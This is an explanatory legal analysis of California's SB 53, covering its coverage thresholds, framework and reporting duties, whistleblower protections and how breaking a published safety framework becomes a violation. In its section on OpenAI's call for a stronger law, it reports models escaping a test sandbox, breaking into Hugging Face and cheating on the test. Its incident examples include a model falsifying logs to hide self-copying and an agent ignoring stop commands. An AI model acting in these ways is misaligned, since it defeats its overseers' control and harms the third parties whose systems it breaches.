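# What California's SB 53 protects when an AI developer departs from its own published safety framework

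## What SB 53 requires and which developers it binds

SB 53 is a California law about the risk of catastrophe from the most computationally expensive artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its central part, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, obliges the largest AI developers to publish a document explaining how they manage that risk, and then to comply with the document. Another part adds whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code. (The law also plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which has little to do with the rest.)

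The statute calls the document a "frontier AI framework". A framework typically names the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, the level at which a capability calls for stronger safeguards, and the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sorts the hacking ability of models into three tiers. A model can reach the top tier by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If the risk that remains after safeguards is higher than OpenAI considers acceptable, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk.

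### Frameworks before the law

Developers wrote safety frameworks for years before a statute required them. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and uses it when deciding what to build and release. OpenAI has a similar document, the Preparedness Framework. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches.

The main evidence for why developers published these frameworks voluntarily is their own accounts, and companies tend to describe their motives favorably. Anthropic says developers should be open about how they assess and manage extreme risks. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as partly an attempt to advance the science of managing such risks. Anthropic also acknowledged that a company can quietly drop a voluntary commitment as models grow more capable or competition intensifies, and gave this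 as a reason to make the practice a legal requirement.

In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature said that major developers had already made creating, using and publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". But not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so the Legislature concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized. It did not say that any developer's safeguards were too weak, though it noted that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

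### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, first proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required outside audits and safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely, and it would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false reassurance (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). He then convened a group of researchers, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose final report of June 2025 favoured transparency and incident reporting. Wiener revised SB 53 to follow that report more closely. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's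 *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that late amendments narrowed the bill further by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

### Who counts as a large frontier developer

Which developers SB 53 covers, and what they must do, depends on two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a model can pass the threshold after its first release. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above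 $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework and comply with it.

SB 53 creates no public register of these companies, and few developers have disclosed how much computing power they used. Outside counts therefore disagree:

- Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models over the line, among them recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to cross it soon.
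- The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, of which only OpenAI was large.
- Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* gives a figure of about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The Brookings article that gives the count also claims that no current model meets the computing threshold, which contradicts the other two sources. It treats revenue as a separate route into the law, but the statute requires a company to pass both tests. Its list is a reasonable guess at which companies have the money and ambition, but it is not evidence about their computing power.

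Developers' own actions are better evidence. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it described as its compliance framework for SB 53, and referred to "frontier AI developers like ourselves". The Institute's later count left Anthropic out, presumably because there were no public figures for its training runs. OpenAI (2026), published on 28 May 2026, is identified in its text as the company's "Frontier AI Framework" under the California Act. So at least two companies treat themselves as bound. Their view does not settle the legal question, but it would be awkward for either to argue the opposite later. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are probably bound too, though the evidence is thinner. Whether xAI is bound depends on a revenue test that restarts each calendar year and includes affiliates.

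The group of covered developers will probably grow. An analysis on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, cites a projection of around 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. These figures count models rather than companies. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Its recommendations go to the Legislature, which alone can change the thresholds.

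### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties in SB 53 refer to "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrower than the everyday phrase. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

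1. giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The scale of harm and the pathway are both necessary. (The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an otherwise useful guide to the law's history, lists them as alternatives, which would make the definition far broader than it is.)

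The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

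The Institute for Law & AI points out some odd results. A risk of 49 deaths is below the threshold. A risk of several hundred deaths may be too, if they would occur at different times and through different channels, because they might not arise from a single incident. The second pathway does not apply when a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, however large the attack. This last gap looks like the most important in practice, because much of the worry about AI and hacking concerns criminals who use a model as a tool.

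Developers can write frameworks that go beyond the definition. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks that a model makes easier for malicious actors, and "harmful manipulation" such as influence operations. It does so partly because OpenAI also uses the document to meet its obligations under European Union rules.

### The ten subjects of a framework

A framework must describe how the developer approaches each of the following:

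1. building national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
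5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report;
7. securing unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that all this happens;
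10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 does not set a required level of safety for any of the ten items. It requires only that the framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" them. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards, and a developer only has to explain "whether and how" it assesses, mitigates and manages catastrophic risks. Under the fifth item, a developer that uses few outside evaluators, or perhaps none, could presumably satisfy the requirement by saying so. Under the second, each developer picks its own thresholds. OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those concerning AI self-improvement, and it has no developed tiers for harmful manipulation.

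SB 53 differs most from SB 1047, the vetoed bill, in letting developers write their own standards. It requires them to comply with those standards and enforces that duty with a civil penalty. SB 1047 would have let the state judge a release against its own standard of unreasonable risk.

### Reports to the public and the state

SB 53 also creates a set of publishing and reporting duties.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | When |
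|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Review at least once a year; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra contents for large ones | The public | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Summary of risk assessments from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies |
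| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Urgent disclosure of an incident | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report need only give a website, a means of contact, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. These summaries are the main public record that outsiders can use to compare a framework with what the developer did for a particular model. Developers can put all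 of this information in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

The summaries of internal use cover models that transparency reports can miss, since a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. The public does not see these summaries, and like the incident reports, they are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

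The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds. The examples here are invented.

- **Unauthorized access to, tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury.** Thieves copy a model, strip out its safeguards and use it to disable a hospital's equipment, and a patient dies.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.** A group makes a nerve agent with expert-level help from a model and kills 60 people.
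- **Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.** An AI agent running part of a factory ignores its operators' commands to stop, and a worker is burned.
- **Deception by a model against its developer, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** A model at work on the company's own code falsifies activity logs to hide that it is copying itself to outside servers. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

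The first three kinds require actual harm. If thieves steal a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the theft alone does not trigger the 15-day report. According to the committee's analysis, a late change to the bill limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". In the Labor Code, SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition, under which property damage is enough for the first kind. That definition helps determine which employees get the special whistleblower protections.

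The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 also does not require a developer to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a danger merely because it is serious. Unless an incident occurs, the closest thing to a warning that the state will routinely receive is the developer's own summary of its internal-use assessments.

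## Three views of what the law achieves

Commentators mostly agree on what SB 53 requires but disagree on what it achieves. Some think it turns safety promises into legal duties, so that an employee who reports a broken promise is reporting a violation of the law. Others think it protects too few people, in too few situations, for this to make much difference. A third group sees SB 53 as mainly a disclosure law and thinks the Legislature was right to let developers decide what to promise. These views are partly compatible, and some people hold parts of more than one.

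### Binding promises that employees can report

The Institute for Law & AI makes the most detailed case for the first view in an analysis from early 2026. Its argument starts with section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute, which predates SB 53. That section bars employers from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, either to a government agency or to someone with suitable authority inside the company. It does not protect reports of conduct that is merely dangerous.

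Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release, and the developer skips the test to meet a launch date. In 2025, breaking a voluntary commitment usually broke no law, so section 1102.5 would have given little protection to an employee who reported the skipped test to the Attorney General. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to comply with their frameworks, so an employee who makes the same report in 2026 is reporting a violation of state law, and section 1102.5 applies whatever the employee's job.

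The same reasoning applies to SB 53's other duties. Employees can report that their company kept a critical safety incident from the state, left required information out of a transparency report, or changed its framework without publishing a justification. They can also report materially false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The Institute says SB 53 allows employees to correct such statements "for the first time ever", though only by going to government authorities, not the public.

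Even so, the Institute calls the whistleblower provisions only a "partial success". It compares them with an ideal law under which:

- people could report all reasonable risks;
- everyone able to spot those risks could report them without fear of retaliation;
- the same people could safely help government investigations;
- the authorities would be equipped to investigate;
- violations would have real consequences.

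It finds that SB 53 partly achieves each of these. The law falls short mostly on dangers that don't break any law, and on what the state does after it receives a report.

Brookings goes further, describing the catastrophic risk standard as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". That seems too strong. A duty of care normally lets a court judge whether a company was careful enough, but under SB 53 developers write their own standards, so a court would mostly be judging whether the company did what it said it would.

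Senator Wiener praised a different part of the law. He told the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 was "a very bold new step" because it protects people who report a safety practice that may not be illegal. He meant the special protections for covered employees, the staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report some dangers even when nobody has broken a law. These protections are new for AI companies, but the newspaper pointed out that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads have done the same for years, as has California's health care law.

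Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defends the protections as a compromise. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. He argued that if too many people qualified for protection, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers. Encode wanted to protect the public while taking seriously the companies' concern about trade secrets.

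### Protection mostly in name

Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, criticized that compromise about two weeks after Newsom signed the bill. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 for requiring companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and post notices of employees' rights. But she concludes that its vague definitions leave the law "all but unusable for whistleblowers".

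She objects that the special protections leave out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work does not directly address the risk of critical safety incidents. Whistleblowers who report a danger that breaks no law must also show that it meets the definition of catastrophic risk, whose threshold of harm she considers arbitrary and difficult to prove. The text also does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, which whistleblower laws typically offer.

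Luskin expects these features to cause harm in litigation. Companies argue for the narrowest reading of each qualifying phrase in a statute, which makes cases slow and expensive. An employee with a valid claim might lose, and one who foresees a long court case may never come forward. Luskin prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a potential violation or security vulnerability in good faith, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

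The San Francisco Public Press reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 after tracing how the bill changed. Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the protection to covered employees, although the Governor's expert panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too. Two organizations that had supported early drafts told the newspaper they were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a danger would cause enough damage to qualify.

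It is harder to establish who asked for the changes. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the law to industry lobbying. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said Anthropic gave "technical assistance". Wiener said he could not recall the details, and the records the Senate released do not show who proposed the amendments. Gandhi, a supporter of the law, gave the most direct evidence that companies pushed for narrower protections.

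Both critics mostly discuss the special protections for covered employees and say much less about section 1102.5, on which the first view rests. The Public Press also claims that, except for a predicted catastrophe, employees have protection only after someone has been hurt. This confuses two parts of the law. The requirement of actual harm comes from the list of critical safety incidents, which helps determine who counts as a covered employee but does not limit what that employee may report. A covered employee may report that the company has broken the law before anyone is hurt. Luskin's version of the list also omits deception by a model, the one kind of incident that requires no harm.

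These mistakes weaken the claim that SB 53 is nearly useless for reporting a departure from a framework. They do less to weaken the critics' complaints about contractors and about employees outside safety roles who see a serious danger that no law or framework forbids.

### A disclosure law that leaves the content to developers

The third view goes back to Newsom's veto of SB 1047. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he accepted that the state should require safety protocols but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. He added that any effective regulation had to "keep pace with the technology itself". The panel he then convened produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". A July 2025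 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the expanded SB 53 in the same terms. When Newsom signed the law, he described it as a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies" in other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

John Bailey takes this view in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026). He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If the Legislature had written a list of required safety tests into the statute, a new kind of capability could make the list obsolete, and the Legislature would have to pass another statute to update it. A developer can revise its framework much sooner.

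*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), adds a second reason, which concerns evidence. It argues that policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, and those who wait may leave society open to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing information for later laws. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Singer and Phillips-Robins, who both co-wrote the report, had made a similar case in October 2025 in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, which called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures" (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

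The Carnegie report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be the last. It says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. The report also expects early decisions about implementation, such as how detailed frameworks must be, to shape California's approach for years. Its writers know the subject well, but some have ties to the parties. One now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

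One can support letting developers decide what their frameworks contain and still favor broad whistleblower protections. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development*, published after the debate over SB 1047, proposed that companies share the case for their models' safety without needing a regulator's approval. It also called whistleblower protections essential for holding companies to their own commitments, and recommended starting from those in the final version of SB 1047. According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 1047 covered contractors and advisers as well as employees.

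Verification is the weakest part of the third view. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that SB 53 holds companies to their commitments, but objects that it provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This seems right about compliance with frameworks, since the Legislature removed the audit requirement and most of what the state receives comes from developers. The lack of verification also gives supporters of a disclosure law a reason to worry about the second view. Without audits, employees are among the few people who can tell whether a published promise matches what happens inside the company, so there is much less verification if they are afraid to report.

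Newsom and Wiener have both indicated that more regulation could follow SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audit requirements could return under the next governor. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that he thought SB 53 would make a good national standard, but that it was too soon to judge how well it worked.

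### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 22 August 2026, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, though the company is itself bound by the law. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an environment meant to be isolated during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models found and used an unknown flaw in a server to reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

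In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI called SB 53 an "important foundation" and asked for two additions. The first would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The second would strengthen cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

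The first request would address a gap in SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident generally does not cover a break-in that exposes confidential information but injures nobody, unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the definition describes.

Some outlets reported OpenAI's call to strengthen SB 53 as a reversal. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law. Engadget dated that opposition to 2024, which cannot be right because the California bill under debate that year was SB 1047. Diario TI looked at OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom and found a request to align state rules with federal and international ones, but no mention of SB 53 by name. It calls the new position a change of emphasis rather than a reversal. That description fits the documents better, though Broadband Breakfast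 does refer to OpenAI's "concerns" about the bill.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to support SB 53 before the hack. A company that expects regulation may well prefer one familiar set of rules to several. The San Francisco Public Press reports that in 2025 OpenAI lobbied New York's governor to bring that state's AI safety bill into line with California's law. In 2026 OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* urged Congress to build on the requirements that California, New York and Illinois now share.

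Still, the request is awkward for anyone who thinks the state should leave the content of safety practices entirely to developers. OpenAI could have promised this monitoring in its own framework, and SB 53 would then have required it to keep the promise. Instead, it asked the state to impose the duty on every developer the law covers. The requests that Engadget and Diario TI describe do not include outside audits or wider whistleblower protections, so they address little of the second view's criticism.

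### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to six questions:

1. When does a departure from a framework become a violation of law, given that frameworks mix firm commitments with general descriptions?
2. How far can a developer control its own promise, by wording it loosely or by changing it before a departure occurs?
3. Which employees may report a departure, and does it matter whether they are covered employees?
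4. What protection does a person who reports receive if the employer retaliates?
5. What can the Attorney General do about a violation, and how would the Attorney General find out about it?
6. Will the state use its powers against a large developer? California's lawsuit against OpenAI bears directly on this.

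## How a departure from the framework becomes a violation of law

Until 2026, an AI developer that ignored its own safety policy usually broke no law. In June 2025, Newsom's expert panel warned that a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol "may not violate any existing laws", a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a month later. The panel suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers who report a broader range of conduct. The Legislature did some of that for covered employees, and it also made it illegal for a large frontier developer to break its own policy.

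Before SB 53, a company that lied to customers about its safety testing could already have faced a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the Attorney General's November 2026 lawsuit relies on that statute and on public nuisance. A broken promise about safety does not automatically fit either claim. Under SB 53, the state can compare what the company did with what it promised in its own framework.

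### The duty to comply

Section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Section 22757.15(a) makes failure to comply with the framework a ground for a civil penalty. The other three grounds are failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited statement, and failing to report a critical safety incident.

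The words "comply with" were a late addition. The draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025 required a developer to write, implement and publish its safety protocol. Supporters already thought this meant following it, and the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, told the committee that the bill would make developers "write, publish, and follow" their protocols. But a company could have argued that it had implemented its protocol by hiring staff and setting up procedures, even if it later had a lapse. By September the bill included "comply with", which leaves little room for that argument. Most of the other changes the committee recorded in September narrowed the bill.

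The Legislative Counsel's digest, the official summary at the start of the enacted law, still mentions only the duties to write, implement and publish a framework. Anyone who reads the digest alone will miss the duty to comply with the framework, which makes a departure from it a violation of law.

A departure can violate the law even if it is small and creates no risk of harm. The July draft would have required auditors to assess whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its protocol, but the California Legislature put no such qualifier in the enacted duty. Under a literal reading, a developer that promises a monthly security review and finishes one a day late has violated state law. SB 53 deals with trivial cases by basing the penalty on the severity of the violation and by letting the Attorney General choose which cases to bring.

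The law's definitions limit this duty. A framework consists of protocols for managing catastrophic risk and applies to the developer's frontier models, but a published safety document can cover more than that. If a developer broke a promise in its document about influence operations, it could argue that the promise was never part of its "frontier AI framework" in the legal sense. A developer that broke a promise about a model too small to count as a frontier model could argue the same. The argument is plausible, though SB 53 also requires courts to construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes.

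Under SB 53, identical conduct can be legal for one company and illegal for another. If two large developers release similar models without outside testing, only a developer that promised such testing in its framework has committed a departure. Newsom's administration has proposed to change this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. If these recommendations became law, skipping a test could be a violation whatever the company had promised.

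### The ban on misstatements

A developer can also violate SB 53 through what it says. Section 22757.12(e) contains two prohibitions:

- No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about implementing or complying with its framework.

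SB 53 does not define "materially". In other areas of law, a false statement is usually material if it would matter to a reasonable person making a relevant decision, and a court would probably apply a similar standard here. A wrong date for a safety test in a system card is unlikely to be material, but a report of a test that never took place almost certainly would be. The ban is not limited to published statements, so it should also cover a false assurance in a confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services.

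The ban has one exception, for a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this exception in September 2025 among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. A statement must meet both conditions. If an executive says that a test took place and sincerely believes it, but never looked at the records and had good reason to doubt it, the statement was made in good faith but may not have been reasonable.

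The exception covers only statements. Its wording is "This subdivision does not apply to a statement", which refers to subdivision (e), where the two prohibitions above appear. The duty to comply is in subdivision (a), which has no exception for good faith. A developer can therefore be excused for saying that it followed its framework and still violate subdivision (a) by having failed to follow it.

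### Whether a departure requires fault

SB 53 does not limit the duty to comply with words like "knowingly" or "recklessly". On a plain reading, a developer fails to comply whether it forgets a promised test or skips it on purpose.

The drafting history supports this reading. One version of the bill set a basic maximum penalty for any violation and a separate one for "willful or reckless" violations. In July 2025 Wiener agreed to replace this with three tiers, based on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe. The lowest tier covered unknowing violations that created no such risk and gave a developer 30 days to fix a first violation without paying a penalty. In both versions an unknowing violation was still a violation, and the developer's state of mind affected only the consequences.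 The enacted law dropped the tiers and the 30-day period and made the penalty depend on "the severity of the violation".

A developer could try to argue from the same history that a court should assume some fault is necessary, because when the Legislature removed the tiers, it also removed the only language that expressly penalized unknowing violations. The developer could add that the Legislature's stated intent was to create more transparency, and that an honest mistake, openly admitted, does little damage to it.

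This argument seems weaker than the plain reading. The Legislature excused honest and reasonable statements in the same section that imposes the duty to comply, and it could easily have excused honest mistakes in conduct too. Still, a court could disagree, and could also consider intent when deciding how severe a violation was.

A framework's wording can also make a violation depend on fault. A developer that promises to "make reasonable efforts to arrange" an outside test complies if it makes those efforts and the test still falls through, but it would not comply if it had promised the test outright.

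### An example: the skipped test

Suppose a company called Meridian is a large frontier developer. Its framework includes this commitment: "Before we release a frontier model, an independent laboratory will test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon." Meridian finishes a model in March. The laboratory cannot start until May, and a competitor is about to launch, so Meridian's managers release the model in April without the test. In a system card published the same day, Meridian claims that it followed its framework and that outside experts tested the model.

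The release is a departure. It happens on the day of the release and no earlier, because until then Meridian could still have kept its promise. (Giving the laboratory access would not itself have been a release in the law's terms, since SB 53 does not count access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating a model as deployment.)

The system card falsely says that outside testing for biological weapons took place. A reader would rely on that claim, and the managers knew the test had not happened, so the good-faith exception does not protect them. The card violates both prohibitions because it misdescribes Meridian's compliance with its framework and its management of catastrophic risk. It probably also violates the requirement that a large developer's transparency report summarize the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, because its summary is false.

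Even if the laboratory tests the model in May and finds it harmless, Meridian has still committed a violation, because it promised a test before release. A good result might persuade a court that the violation was less severe.

Small changes to the facts make a large difference to the result.

| Change to the facts | Is there a departure? | Is there a misstatement? |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory tested an earlier version, and Meridian honestly believes that it tested the final one | Yes | Not if the belief was reasonable |
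| The system card admits that the test did not happen | Yes | No |
| Meridian uses the model only inside the company and publishes no system card | Only if it promised a test before internal use | Only if it falsely claims elsewhere that the test happened |
| Meridian and its affiliates had revenue of $400 million last year | No, because it has no duty to keep a framework | Yes, but SB 53 provides no penalty |
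| A federal contract forbids showing the model to outsiders | Probably not | Yes, if Meridian still claims that the test happened |

If Meridian made an honest mistake, the result depends on the information available to its staff. If the laboratory sent a signed certificate naming the final version, relying on it was reasonable even if the certificate was wrong. If the laboratory's report named the earlier version on its first page and nobody at Meridian opened it, the belief was sincere but careless, and the exception probably doesn't apply. Once Meridian discovers the error, it can't repeat the claim in good faith. SB 53 does not settle whether leaving the old system card online counts as repeating it.

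If Meridian admits that it departed from its framework, it avoids a misstatement, but the admission does not excuse the departure. It also gives the Attorney General evidence against the company, which creates an incentive not to be honest. Leaving the subject out is not safe either, because Meridian has to summarize the involvement of outside evaluators and its report would be incomplete. Meridian might prefer to change the framework before the release, which raises the question of how freely a developer can do so.

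Meridian promised tests before release. If it uses the model only internally and never releases it, it has not broken that promise and does not have to publish a transparency report. But its framework must also cover extensive internal use. If Meridian promised an outside test before such use too, skipping the test is a departure, and people outside the company would have almost no way to notice. If Meridian's confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services falsely claimed that the test took place, that would be a misstatement.

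SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. A contract for a classified model that forbids outside access would seem to meet that standard. A contract with a tight delivery date probably would not, because Meridian could run the test and still meet the deadline by starting sooner. A federal contract also would not excuse Meridian for releasing the same model to the public without a test if the contract did not prevent testing.

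### What smaller frontier developers can violate

The version of Meridian with $400 million in revenue is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It may publish a safety framework voluntarily. If it then breaks the framework, SB 53 does not make that a violation, so it is in roughly the same position as every developer before 2026.

Meridian's system card could still violate the law, because every frontier developer must avoid material misstatements about catastrophic risk and its management. A false claim that outside experts tested a model for biological weapons is clearly such a misstatement. A false but vaguer claim that Meridian "followed its safety framework" probably is too. The specific ban on misstating compliance covers only large developers, but a statement about following a catastrophic-risk policy is also a statement about managing catastrophic risk.

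The Institute for Law & AI summarizes the law as prohibiting large frontier developers from misstating catastrophic risk, but the statute also prohibits smaller frontier developers from doing so. The difference matters less in practice because the penalty clause begins with the words "A large frontier developer that", so the Attorney General cannot use that clause against a smaller developer for a misstatement. Nor can the Attorney General use it to enforce a smaller developer's duties to publish a basic transparency report and to report critical safety incidents.

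The gap may be a result of how the bill changed. The July 2025 draft had a single category, the "large developer", which carried all the duties and faced all the penalties. Later amendments added a second category of frontier developers with lighter duties, but the penalty clause still covered only large developers. The Legislature may also have intended this result, since its findings mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. Either way, a smaller developer's misstatement still violates California law, which matters for employees who might report it under section 1102.5.

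The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, and SB 53 has no grace period for a company that has just become large. Suppose Meridian's revenue first passes $500 million during 2026. Releasing a model without a test that it promised in a voluntary framework would not be a departure under SB 53 in December 2026, but it would be in January 2027.

### How redactions can hide a broken promise

This assumes that people can read what the developer promised. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published framework when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. There are good reasons to allow this, because the details of a test for biological weapons capability, for example, could help someone train a model to pass the test or build a weapon.

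Suppose Meridian's framework contains the sentence "We will not release a model that scores above 50 on the laboratory's test", with the number blacked out in the public version. Meridian then releases a model that scored 62. This is a departure, since the duty to comply applies to the framework and SB 53 makes no exception for redacted terms. But an outsider who learns the score cannot tell that it exceeded the limit. Meridian may also be able to redact the score from its transparency report, because the same redaction rule applies there.

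SB 53 allows a developer to redact only what is necessary for one of the law's listed purposes, which do not include avoiding embarrassment. The developer must describe the character and justification of its redactions, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. So readers of Meridian's framework should at least learn that Meridian withheld a test threshold for public safety reasons.

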